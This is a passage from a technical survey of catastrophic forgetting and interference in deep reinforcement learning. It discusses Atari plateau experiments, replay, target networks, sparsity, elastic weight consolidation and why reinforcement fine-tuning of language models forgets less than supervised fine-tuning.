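In Pong, where the second agent had also made no further progress, training on almost any segment reduced the error in nearly all the others. This is probably because a new point changes little except the scoreboard. The ball, the paddles and the best way of playing stay the same, so a correction in one segment is usually right for the rest. Q*bert, in which a character hops around a pyramid of cubes, was similar, except that training on later segments consistently increased the error at the very beginning of the game.

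Fedus and colleagues studied the first five segments of Montezuma's Revenge, which include taking the first key and leaving the first room. Training on any one segment reduced the error on that segment and increased it on the other four. Scoring in this game marks real progress, after which the player faces new objects or a new room. The screen shows only the current room, so the network uses the same weights to learn about quite different pictures.

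Breakout also showed strong interference, with training on later segments harming earlier ones more than the reverse. The ball and paddle stay the same throughout, but the bricks disappear as the score rises. The same ball position can therefore lead to many more points early in the game than late, which may explain why corrections for one stage are wrong for another.

These matrices are good evidence that segments of a single game can interfere with each other, but they show changes in value estimates, not in play. The changes are relative, so a large increase may be unimportant if the original error was tiny. The matrices also don't show whether the damage lasts.

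In Montezuma's Revenge, the replay buffer brought the segments back into training unevenly. Fedus and colleagues tracked which segments the training batches came from. At first, almost all the data came from the first segment because the agent had found no others. Later the batches contained all five, then mostly the last, and with longer training the mix swung back and forth. Rainbow makes these swings worse by sampling experience with large TD errors more often. Fedus and colleagues report that the mix can also shift under uniform sampling, since an agent that spends a long time at the edge of what it knows fills the buffer with experience from there.

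### The new starting point

Fedus and colleagues conclude that interference was the only important factor left to explain the plateaus. But their second agent differed from the first in several ways besides having separate weights, and some of these could also have raised its score.

An agent that starts beyond the difficult part gets far more data about what comes next. If the first agent reaches the plateau in one episode out of 20, an agent that starts there gets 20 times as many chances per episode to learn about later states. Doubling the training time only doubles the first agent's chances, so a shortage of data could still explain why longer training helped so little. The first agent's buffer contained some of this experience, but perhaps not enough.

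The new start also makes exploration easier, since the second agent can't fail before reaching that point. Fedus and colleagues note the resemblance to Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to the edge of what it has explored and continues from there. A starting state picked for its high score may also come from an unusually lucky episode, which would give the second agent an advantage before it had learned anything.

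Training a single network with half its episodes starting at the beginning of the game and half at the plateau would help to separate these explanations. If the network learned to play both parts, the original agent's main problem was a lack of data from the later part. If it kept forgetting one part while learning the other, despite regular training on both, interference would be the better explanation.

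### Fresh data and the weight of early experience

The second agent also trains without the first agent's old experience, which might have helped by itself, because stored data from earlier in training can hold an agent back. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested this in another setting in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. An agent that made nine updates for every step performed poorly, but a new agent with random weights learned quickly from the poor performer's stored experience. The old data were good enough to learn from, so the poor performance came from what training had done to the original network.

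An agent with primacy bias overfits its earliest experience and then learns badly from what follows. In an extreme test, researchers made 100,000 updates on an agent's first 100 steps before letting it continue normally. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

Failing to learn from rare rewards can look just like a shortage of rewards. In a version of cart-pole where the agent earns a reward only for swinging the pole up and balancing it, one agent made no progress. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues found that about 2% of the trajectories in its buffer had reached the goal, so it had found the reward repeatedly without learning from it. Another agent learned a nearly perfect policy when they periodically reinitialised its last layers but kept its buffer.

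Such a reset erases part of what the network has learned, so it cannot work by preventing forgetting. The primacy bias is closer to the opposite problem, in which early learning is too hard to displace. It could cause a plateau even in an agent that retains all its old skills.

A moderate amount of forgetting may be useful. When Sanati and colleagues varied the momentum and size of networks learning a regression task, the fastest learners were not those that forgot least. Their deep Q-network on cart-pole also forgot more while its TD loss was rising and less as the loss came back down. Evidence that an agent forgets within a single task therefore doesn't establish that forgetting limits its learning.

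### Lost plasticity and the copied weights

A network that has lost plasticity would also stall, and a new network would then do better simply because it can still learn. This is a serious possibility when rewards are rare. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) took saved copies of agents at different stages of training and taught each to reproduce random target values. In most games, later copies did modestly worse. In games with rare rewards, some agents had a more severe problem: their features for different states had collapsed into a few dimensions or almost to zero. When nearly every target is zero, a network can fit them all without telling the states apart, which leaves it badly prepared for the first reward.

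They tried to prevent this by adding extra outputs to the network and training them to stay close to scaled-up versions of their initial values. With this change, a Double DQN agent that had earned nothing in Montezuma's Revenge scored higher than ordinary Rainbow, although it still explored only by taking occasional random actions. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained an agent on the same game using proximal policy optimization and a bonus for unfamiliar states. The agent earned more when they kept pulling its weights slightly towards their initial values or towards fresh random ones. Both results suggest that poor features or lost plasticity account for some of the game's difficulty.

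Lost plasticity is unlikely to be the main reason for Rainbow's gains in the Memento experiment, though it may have contributed to those of the deep Q-network. The best evidence is a variant in which the second agent started with an exact copy of the first agent's weights. If the first agent's network could no longer learn, the copy should have stalled too. In Montezuma's Revenge, the copy quickly got past the plateau, as did a network with random weights. Across all the games, Rainbow did better with the copied weights and the deep Q-network did better with random ones, but neither difference was large.

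The result with copied weights also shows that a fresh network is not necessary. It does not rule out an effect from the new starting point or the new data, because the copy had both. A partly damaged network might also manage just the later rooms, where it has less to learn, and still fail at the whole game.

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, changed the network while leaving the starting point and the stored data alone. Partway through training, they froze its last two layers and added new, randomly initialised ones whose output started at zero:

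output = old layers (frozen) + new layers (learning) − initial copy of the new layers (frozen)

At first the last two terms cancel, so the agent behaves exactly as before and has the same number of weights to train. If it then escapes a plateau, lost plasticity most likely caused the plateau. Agents did about as well when the old layers could keep changing, so the improvement probably didn't come from protecting what those layers had learned. Resetting only the optimiser's stored statistics had little effect.

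They applied this to a Double DQN agent in 57 Atari games. Scores improved consistently in 12 games and slightly in 18, hardly changed in 24 and fell in three. Breakout was one of the 12, so lost plasticity may explain part of what the Memento experiment found there. The score in Montezuma's Revenge hardly changed, but this is little evidence of what caused Rainbow's plateau. In tests by Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, the same kind of agent never earned any reward in that game, so new layers would have had almost nothing to learn from.

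In the shooting game Assault, a plateau had a different cause. The agent stalled at about 2,800 points, and adding new layers did not help. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues watched a recording of better play and saw that enemies begin to appear from the sides at about that score. Until then the agent had only needed to shoot upwards, and it had learned not to use the sideways shots it now needed. The researchers attributed this plateau to exploration.

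Juliani and Ash leave open how to separate lost plasticity from the kind of interference that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues describe. It would help to test retention by returning the copied agent to the start of the game after it has learned the rooms beyond the plateau. If interference had held the original agent back, the copy should now play the early rooms badly. Wołczyk and colleagues tested skill in room seven when training went in the opposite direction, from later rooms to earlier ones. They used a different agent, but it lost skill, which makes interference a credible cause of Rainbow's plateau in the same game.

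## What the remedies show about the causes

To investigate why Rainbow stopped improving, researchers can remove one suspected cause and check whether forgetting falls. The agent's learning curve alone cannot show the cause. Several standard remedies can serve as such tests, but each also changes other things, and an agent's score can rise even if it forgets just as much.

### Replay and the order of the data

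In 1992, Long-Ji Lin proposed experience replay, which means training on random draws from a replay buffer. Deep Q-networks later made the method standard, mostly as a way to learn more from each step of a single task. *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (2025) says that replay speeds up learning and weakens the correlation between successive examples.

Replay can shuffle only the transitions still in the buffer. Most agents discard the oldest transition when the buffer is full. Reservoir sampling instead keeps a random sample of the agent's whole history. When the t-th transition arrives at a full buffer of capacity N, it enters with probability N/t and replaces a stored transition chosen at random. After 10 million steps, an ordinary buffer of 1 million transitions holds only the last tenth of the agent's experience, while a reservoir of the same size holds about one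 transition in ten from every period.

Replay differs from reshuffling a labelled dataset because old transitions record what an earlier policy did, whereas old labels are still correct. Q-learning can use these transitions anyway, because its target depends only on what followed the action. Policy-gradient methods have to correct for the change in policy, usually by weighting each example by the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the old policy chose an action half the time and the current one chooses it a tenth of the time, the example gets a weight of 0.2.

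Rolnick, Schwarz and colleagues tested replay specifically as a remedy for forgetting in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018). Their method, CLEAR, normally trains a policy and a value function on equal amounts of new and replayed experience. On the replayed half it adds two "cloning" penalties:

- The policy penalty is the KL divergence between the action probabilities at the time and the current ones. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another.)
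- The value penalty is the squared difference between the value estimate at the time and the current one.

The agent learned three tasks in a repeating cycle in a simulated 3D world. The table shows its average reward over all of training, alongside the results for agents that could not forget because they used separate networks or trained on all the tasks at once.

| Training | Finding objects | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
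|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| One network, all tasks at once | 32.4 | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| One network, one task after another | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| CLEAR, half replay | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| CLEAR without cloning | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| CLEAR, replay only | 31.1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |

A single network learned all three tasks together at least as well as separate networks did, so it was large enough and the tasks did not conflict. The drop in performance under sequential training therefore came from the order of the data. Replay without cloning closed 59% to 74% of the gap between sequential and simultaneous training, depending on the task, and adding cloning raised this to 75% to 93%.

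These averages reflect learning speed as well as memory. Replay continues to train the agent on tasks it is not currently practising, and in the replay-only run the scores on those tasks kept rising. The learning curves are better evidence about forgetting, and they show that with CLEAR the scores hardly dropped when the task switched.

The buffer could also be fairly small. When training lasted 900 million frames, a buffer of 5 million did only slightly worse than one of 450 million. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the small drop in performance may come from overfitting to the few stored examples.

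A large buffer also has a drawback, because it dilutes new experience. If an agent has finished nine equally long tasks and is a tenth of the way through another, the new task makes up only about 1% of a reservoir. When Rolnick and colleagues trained an agent on replay alone, it learned a new task less well the later they introduced it. The timing made no difference when half the data was fresh. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) describes a similar tradeoff in image classifiers, where a large store of old examples reduces forgetting of old tasks but weakens learning on new ones.

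Replay can also preserve behaviour that has become wrong. Rolnick and colleagues warn that cloning an old policy could do harm if the available actions changed. In Elsayed and colleagues' experiment with the simulated ant, the performance of an agent with a million stored transitions collapsed when the floor's friction changed. Storing all the old data does not guarantee retention either. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that the order of tasks can affect forgetting even when training includes all of that data.

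A better score with replay has other possible explanations. Hess and colleagues point out that replay also restores co-observation, the separate benefit of seeing old and new examples together. *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) presents replay as a remedy for lost plasticity. Shen and colleagues found that replay reduced forgetting in language models, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) adds that forgetting also depends on model capacity, dataset size and learning rates.

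### Learning to park in four ways

If old data in the buffer protect an agent from forgetting, the agent should start to forget as those data run out. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues observed something close to this in a driving simulator (*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Their agents learned to park in perpendicular spaces, then in diagonal spaces at 25° and 50°, and finally in parallel ones, with 500,000 steps on each.

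One study compared three kinds of agent. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learned from a buffer of its last million steps, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) used only fresh data from its current policy. Drama learned a world model, a network that simulates the environment, and trained a PPO agent inside that model.

When the second task began, PPO and Drama quickly lost their ability to park in perpendicular spaces. SAC kept it until about step 1.25 million. The size of the buffer and the length of the tasks determine what SAC was training on:

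| Step | Perpendicular | Diagonal, 25° | Diagonal, 50° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1,250,000 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1,500,000 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

SAC thus began to forget while a quarter of its stored data still came from the first task. Either that share was too small, or the third task interfered more than the second had.

In another run, Nolle and colleagues chose the task at random for each episode. All three agents then reached success rates similar to those of agents trained on a single task. PPO could therefore retain all four tasks without a replay buffer, as long as it kept training on all of them. This supports the view that the order of the data caused the forgetting.

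The world model did not clearly protect against forgetting. Nolle and colleagues suggest that a model of how a car moves may carry over between tasks, while the policy trained inside it remains specific to one task.

SAC and PPO differ in much more than their use of stored data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of replay. Giving SAC buffers of several sizes would be a better test, because a larger buffer should delay the forgetting. Some of the low scores also had little to do with forgetting. All three agents struggled with parallel parking even when they trained on nothing else, partly because the reward suited perpendicular spaces. When the tasks came in reverse order, starting with parallel parking, the agents did worse on the later tasks.

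### Holding the targets still

Shuffling doesn't stop bootstrapped targets from changing. For that, agents use a target network, which holds the targets still until its next refresh.

In the earlier example with overlapping features, each update on s₁ wrongly raised the estimate for s₂, which in turn raised the target for s₁. With a target network, the estimate of s₂ used in the target would remain 0, so the target would stay at 1 and the updates would stop. Training on s₂ before the next refresh could correct the error before it entered any target. Otherwise, the refresh would raise the target to 1.45 and the drift would resume, but the target would rise once per refresh instead of once per update.

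Frozen targets also delay useful information. With a lookup table and one-step targets, the effect of a newly discovered reward spreads back only one state per refresh. If refreshes are 100 updates apart, it takes about 3,000 updates to spread back 30 states.

In a 2023 comparison of 720 agents, Liu and colleagues found that agents with target networks had less interference and less performance degradation in both cart-pole and Acrobot. Part of the difference in interference may come from how it was measured, which was by changes in TD error. Without a target network, an update can change this error by moving either the estimate or its target. A target network keeps the target fixed within each iteration, and the measure leaves out the jump that occurs when the network is refreshed. The lower degradation is stronger evidence because it depends on the rewards the agents earned.

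The result suggests that moving targets contribute to instability, but it does not show how much of that instability is forgetting. Target networks can also prevent divergence, which can happen without forgetting.

### Sparse representations

In *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of overlap while leaving the data in their natural order. They trained networks on a batch of recorded experience, with or without a penalty that encouraged sparse activity. Then they froze all but the last layer and let an agent learn with Sarsa from one transition at a time, without replay or a target network. Sarsa resembles Q-learning but bootstraps from the action the agent actually takes next.

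Only the last layer was learning, so the linear formula for interference applies exactly. The sparse network learned well in all four test environments, roughly matching tile coding. The ordinary network did poorly, and it learned nothing in Catcher, a game of catching falling objects.

In one environment, pairs drawn from five widely separated states shared an average of 8.8 active units out of 256 in the sparse network and 54 in the ordinary one. The sparse network's value estimates stayed in the right order and settled near the true values. The ordinary network's estimates tended to fall together, as they would if correcting the estimates for some states also changed the estimates for others.

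Other ways of limiting overfitting did not work consistently, so the benefit was probably not just better regularisation. For example, dropout, which switches off random units during training, did well only in the environment where it also produced a fairly sparse representation. The study is therefore good evidence that overlap harms an agent learning online. However, local features may also make sharp changes in value easier to fit, which would help even an agent that forgot nothing.

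Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton (2019), in *Learning Sparse Representations Incrementally in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the same benefit appears when a deep Q-network learns its features and values together. One of their methods penalised the squared activations in the last hidden layer. In Mountain Car, every step cost a point except the one that reached the top, so the total reward shows how often the car got there in 200,000 steps:

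| Buffer size | Ordinary deep Q-network | With activation penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 143 | 531 |
| 1,000 | 973 | 1,334 |
| 5,000 | 1,115 | 1,401 |
| 20,000 | 1,063 | 1,424 |
| 80,000 | 696 | 1,437 |

The ordinary agent did badly with a very small replay buffer, as expected if replay protects it from interference. It also did worse with the largest buffer than with a medium one, while the agent with the sparsity penalty did not. The agent with the penalty outperformed the ordinary one when only 100 transitions were stored, which suggests that reducing overlap between representations can partly make up for poorly mixed data.

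Sparsity and performance were less closely linked than this table suggests. Of two methods that penalised the weights, the one with less overlap had the larger drop in performance with the largest buffer. In Catcher, the sparsest network earned less reward than the ordinary one, probably because the penalty had made too many units permanently inactive. Only 38 of its 256 units were ever active, compared with 155 in the ordinary network.

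These silent units also distort the measurement of overlap. If a network has few working units, two states can share only a few, even if both activate nearly all of them. Dividing the overlap by the number of working units changed the ranking of the methods. This complicates the comparison with French's activation sharpening, which reduced overlap in much smaller networks.

### Breaking up generalisation at the input

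Ghiassian, Rafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Performance in Reinforcement Learning by Breaking Generalization in Neural Networks*, changed only the network's input. In Mountain Car, the raw input is the car's position and velocity. A typical first-layer unit is active on one whole side of a line through this two-dimensional space, so it responds to many unrelated states. Ghiassian and colleagues instead divided the range of each variable into 20 intervals and gave each interval its own input, which was 1 when the value fell inside the interval and 0 otherwise. They also tried tile coding. Both methods let units respond to small regions of the space.

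The five agents tested ranged from a plain network to one with replay, a target network and the Adam optimiser. The new inputs usually sped up learning and never made it worse, and they made the choice of step size less critical.

The new inputs also reduced the average cosine between the output gradients of different states when the task was to predict values under a fixed policy. Because the policy was fixed, the agent's own behaviour could not have caused the difference. But Ghiassian and colleagues could not apply the measure to agents that chose their own actions, and they call the link with better control only suggestive. Values in Mountain Car change abruptly between neighbouring states, so the new inputs may have helped simply by making those values easier to fit.

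Gradient overlap in their networks also fell as the number of hidden units rose from 5 to 75. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents with wider layers, from 64 to 512 units, tended to have more interference and degradation. The two studies used different measures and tasks, so they do not establish a general effect of width in agents.

Separating states cannot prevent forgetting when the correct output for a single state changes over time. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* describes forgetting in agents that stored their values in lookup tables. When two tasks use the same table entry, learning the second can overwrite the value learned for the first.

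### Training a network to interfere less

Instead of choosing a sparse representation in advance, online-aware training looks for weights that will suffer little from future updates. Liu and colleagues define its objective as the loss that remains after n further training steps:

objective = average loss on a set of transitions after n updates on that set

The earlier formula for gradient alignment implies that the loss after several updates is lower when the gradients for different batches are aligned, so the objective favours weights for which learning from one batch helps with others.

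Liu and colleagues optimised this with a method called Reptile. At each step, the program copies the network and gives the copy 5 to 20 ordinary updates on different random batches. It then moves the original weights part of the way towards the copy's:

new weights = old weights + α × (copy's weights − old weights)

Without target networks, this reduced interference and degradation in both cart-pole and Acrobot and raised the agents' rewards. In Acrobot, it turned an agent that mostly failed into one that learned reasonably well. With target networks, which had already reduced interference, it helped noticeably in cart-pole but only slightly in Acrobot. One would expect this pattern if interference was the problem.

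Two controls make the explanation more credible. Larger batches did not reliably reduce interference, so the benefit did not come just from seeing more data. Directly rewarding gradient alignment helped less than online-aware training. However, the objective also rewards fast learning, and the copy's extra updates change how the optimiser works. Either could raise the score without improving retention.

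*Some Thoughts about Learning Predictions Online* (White, 2019) connects this approach with sparse representations. When no activation is negative, two representations are orthogonal only if no unit is active in both, so nearly orthogonal representations are likely to be sparse. White and Khurram Javed also used a related objective to train representations for supervised tasks, and these representations became highly sparse.

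### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) leaves the representation alone and protects the weights that mattered most for an old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add a penalty to the loss on the new task, B:

total loss = loss on B + sum over all weights i of (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is the weight's current value, θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of the old task A, and λ sets how strongly the penalty protects A. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which estimates its importance by measuring how much the network's output probabilities on A change when the weight changes slightly. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights.

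The two-weight network from the beginning shows the benefit and a limitation of EWC. It had learned A, with input (1, 1) and output 1, using two weights of 0.5. It then learned B, with input (1, 0) and correct output 0. The weights are equally important for A, so both have F = 1. With λ = 1, training on B ends with weights of 0.25 and 0.5. The output for A falls to 0.75, instead of 0.5 without the penalty, but the output for B stops at 0.25. Weights of 0 and 1 would fit both inputs, but EWC doesn't reach this solution because it penalises each weight separately, without accounting for how the second weight could make up for a change in the first.

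On sequences of digit-recognition tasks, EWC allowed a network to learn new tasks without losing the old ones. In a replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found much less forgetting, but slightly slower learning.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained deep Q-networks on ten Atari games in random order, returning to each game several times. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. With ordinary training, the total across all ten games stayed below 1 out of 10. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the agent learned several games, although it did not match ten separate networks, one for each game.

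The researchers' agent also had help from a module for recognising the current game, a separate replay buffer for each game and a few game-specific weights. The measure of importance was also imperfect. When they added noise to weights in directions that should not have affected the output, the agent's score still fell.

Later tests with agents were less favourable to EWC. On a sequence of Atari games, CLEAR performed significantly better than EWC without any signal of when the game changed. In the parking study, PPO's success rate on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 90 percentage points by the end of training. The best EWC setting that Nolle and colleagues tried reduced this drop only to 76 points. The penalty may have protected the wrong weights, so this weak result does not show that changes to important weights are harmless.

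### Projected gradients and the need for boundaries

Projecting gradients can find the solution that EWC missed. The output gradient for A in the small network is (1, 1). Training on B alone would change the weights in the direction (−1, 0), but removing the component along (1, 1) leaves (−0.5, 0.5). Each step then lowers the first weight and raises the second by the same amount, so the output for A stays at 1 as the weights approach 0 and 1.

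Orthogonal gradient descent and gradient projection memory protect old tasks by keeping new weight updates orthogonal to certain directions. Orthogonal gradient descent takes these directions from the output gradients of old examples, while gradient projection memory takes them from the activations in each layer. In *Towards Guarantees for Parameter Isolation in Continual Learning* (2023), Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues prove that orthogonal gradient descent prevents forgetting if training on each task ends near a minimum of its loss and the solutions to all the tasks lie close together. Later tasks cannot use the protected directions, so a long sequence of tasks may leave little room for learning.

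The proof concerns supervised learning, with a separate dataset for each task. EWC also depends on identifying when a task has ended, because it then records the weights and their importance. An agent that learns a single task usually has no such endpoint. The mix of states it visits changes gradually, and its early value estimates describe a policy it has since abandoned, so protecting them could preserve old errors.

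Some related methods need no boundaries. For example, Han and colleagues used an optimiser on video that projects out recent gradients. This limits the damage from repetitive data but does not identify older skills that need protection.

In Wołczyk and colleagues' NetHack experiment, training had one clear boundary, between pretraining and fine-tuning, and the pretrained policy was worth keeping. EWC helped, but much less than behavioural cloning on stored states did.

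## Why reinforcement fine-tuning of language models often forgets less

A pretrained language model already has many abilities, so researchers can test them before and after fine-tuning. Several teams have compared supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning this way, and most found that supervised fine-tuning weakened those abilities more. Their results are the strongest evidence against the general claim that reinforcement learning causes more forgetting than supervised learning.

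### Equal gains, unequal losses

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in simulation. For mathematics and chemistry, they took the supervised example answers from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, and kept only the correct ones. Reinforcement fine-tuning of the language model used GRPO on the same prompts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no penalty for moving away from the original model.

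The language models were tested for forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered common sense, factual knowledge, following instructions and programming. The robot model was tested on opening and closing drawers.

Training a model harder on a new task usually makes it lose more of its old abilities, so comparing one run of each method would prove little. Shenfeld and colleagues instead trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. For each method, they found the best old-task performance achieved at each level of new-task performance.

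At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities than supervised models did. Their scores on benchmarks of those abilities hardly changed as they learned, whereas the supervised models' scores fell. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even a small gain from supervised training came with a sharp drop in the benchmark scores. On the chemistry questions, supervised models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started with better general abilities than the 3-billion-parameter model, but they also lost some of those abilities as they improved on the new task.

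### Distance from the base model

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whichever method had trained the model. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original, or base, model and the fine-tuned one, measured on prompts from the new task:

KL = average over new prompts of [sum over answers of base probability × log(base probability / fine-tuned probability)]

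A thorough search with language models would have taken too much compute, so the researchers built a small version of the problem. They pretrained a three-layer network on 500 pictures of digits and 500 of clothes, then fine-tuned it on only the digits and tested whether it still recognised the clothes. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 for a picture of a 4. One supervised version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded any answer of the right parity.

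The supervised networks again forgot more at the same accuracy. But across all the methods, forgetting followed a single curve as a function of KL divergence. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%, and changes in hidden activations explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, the fit with KL divergence was looser, explaining 71% of the variation.

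This predictor needs no data from the old tasks, which is useful because nobody can list everything a language model knows. Its success is also surprising, since a model's answers to chemistry questions could change without affecting its programming ability. In the small network, the training steps that changed the KL most also tended to point in the direction that increased the loss on clothes. This links the predictor to gradient alignment, but Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why the two are related.

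### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the base model gives them probabilities of 30%, 10% and 60%. A and B are correct, and C is wrong. A model that answers only A or B, in any proportion, solves the task perfectly, but some proportions are further from the base model than others.

On-policy training samples answers from the model itself, which mostly produces C, sometimes A and occasionally B. If C is wrong, and a wrong answer gets no reward and causes no update, the training signal comes only from the correct answers, A and B, in the 3 to 1 ratio at which the model already produces them. The update moves the model slightly towards that mixture, and the next samples come from the updated model. Supervised learning on a teacher's answers doesn't depend on that ratio. If the teacher always writes B, training pushes the probability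 of B towards 100%, however unlikely B was under the original model.

| Perfect solution | A | B | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the base model's preferences | 75% | 25% | 0.92 |
| Copy a teacher that always writes A | 100% | 0% | 1.20 |
| Copy a teacher that always writes B | 0% | 100% | 2.30 |

The KL in this table weights each answer by its probability under the fine-tuned model, the reverse of the earlier formula. Shenfeld and colleagues use this reversed version in their theory, and in the small network it predicted forgetting almost as well as the earlier one (R² of 0.93). They prove that discarding a model's wrong answers gives the perfectly accurate distribution closest to that model. If training matches this distribution exactly and the process is repeated, the model converges to the perfectly accurate policy closest to the base model, among those the network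 can represent.

Neural networks do not strictly meet the conditions of the proof, as the researchers note, and ordinary gradient steps can miss the minimum KL even with three answers. Policy-gradient training reinforces A more than B because the policy samples A more often. If the policy has one adjustable score per answer and takes very small exact gradient steps until it is 99% accurate, it ends with about 95% probability on A and 4% on B. Its KL is then 1.02, compared with a minimum of 0.86 for the same accuracy.

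In principle, a supervised method with well-chosen labels can therefore do better than reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with the digits. For each picture, they calculated the distribution of correct labels closest to the pretrained network's predictions and drew supervised labels from it. Training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did at the same accuracy. Supervised training on labels from a network that had already learned by reinforcement matched reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depended on how far the training answers were from the network's existing ones, rather than on whether training used rewards.

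### On-policy data, negative examples and the KL penalty

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same ranking in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or combine numbers into a target sum, then tested it on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two safety datasets. A larger Llama model generated the answers used for supervised training.

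Each cell below gives the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and task | Supervised | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
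| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

In three of the six cases, GRPO learned more than supervised training and still forgot almost nothing, so learning less cannot explain its better retention there.

Lai and colleagues had also reported in 2025 that reinforcement fine-tuning forgets less, but the teams disagree about why. Shenfeld and colleagues describe Lai's explanation as learning from negative examples, meaning wrong answers that training makes less likely. Chen and colleagues describe the same explanation as a protective effect of how the algorithm calculates advantages. The two descriptions overlap, because a negative advantage makes a wrong answer less likely.

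Shenfeld and colleagues tested the role of negative examples on the chemistry questions, using four methods:

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from other models | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

In Shenfeld's comparison, SimPO, which trains a model to prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, caused roughly as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. REINFORCE behaved like GRPO, even though wrong answers caused no updates under REINFORCE. Chen and colleagues' REINFORCE results agree with this, but they are weaker evidence because their REINFORCE models often learned much less than their GRPO models, whereas Shenfeld's comparison accounted for differences in learning.

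Many reinforcement fine-tuning runs include an explicit penalty on KL divergence from the initial model. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the trade-off between gains on the new task and losses on other tasks stayed much the same, except when Llama models were learning to follow instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language and robot models without a penalty, so it cannot explain their results. Lai and colleagues also thought the penalty was not the main factor.

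That leaves on-policy data as the best-supported explanation, but "on-policy" means more than choosing labels near the base model. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the initial model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs. By the argument about A and B, these answers should be nearly ideal labels. Yet a 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost an average of 34.6 points on other tasks after learning general knowledge this way, compared with 0.3 under GRPO.

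A likely reason is that a few fixed samples only roughly represent the model's preferences, and repeated training can push the model well past them. Unlike fresh samples, fixed ones don't reflect how the model has changed during training. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then fell short on the new task even after ten epochs. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised training, with little or no forgetting. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2026) similarly reports that when models learned jigsaw puzzles, supervised training preserved more prior knowledge if it used answers like those that reinforcement learning generates.

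Chen and colleagues also found that KL predicted forgetting less well than it had in Shenfeld's small network. Across their smaller models, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52. On general knowledge, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model moved further from its base when it copied the larger Llama than when it trained on its own initial answers (a KL of 48.4 against 39.3), but it forgot less (28.9 points against 34.6).

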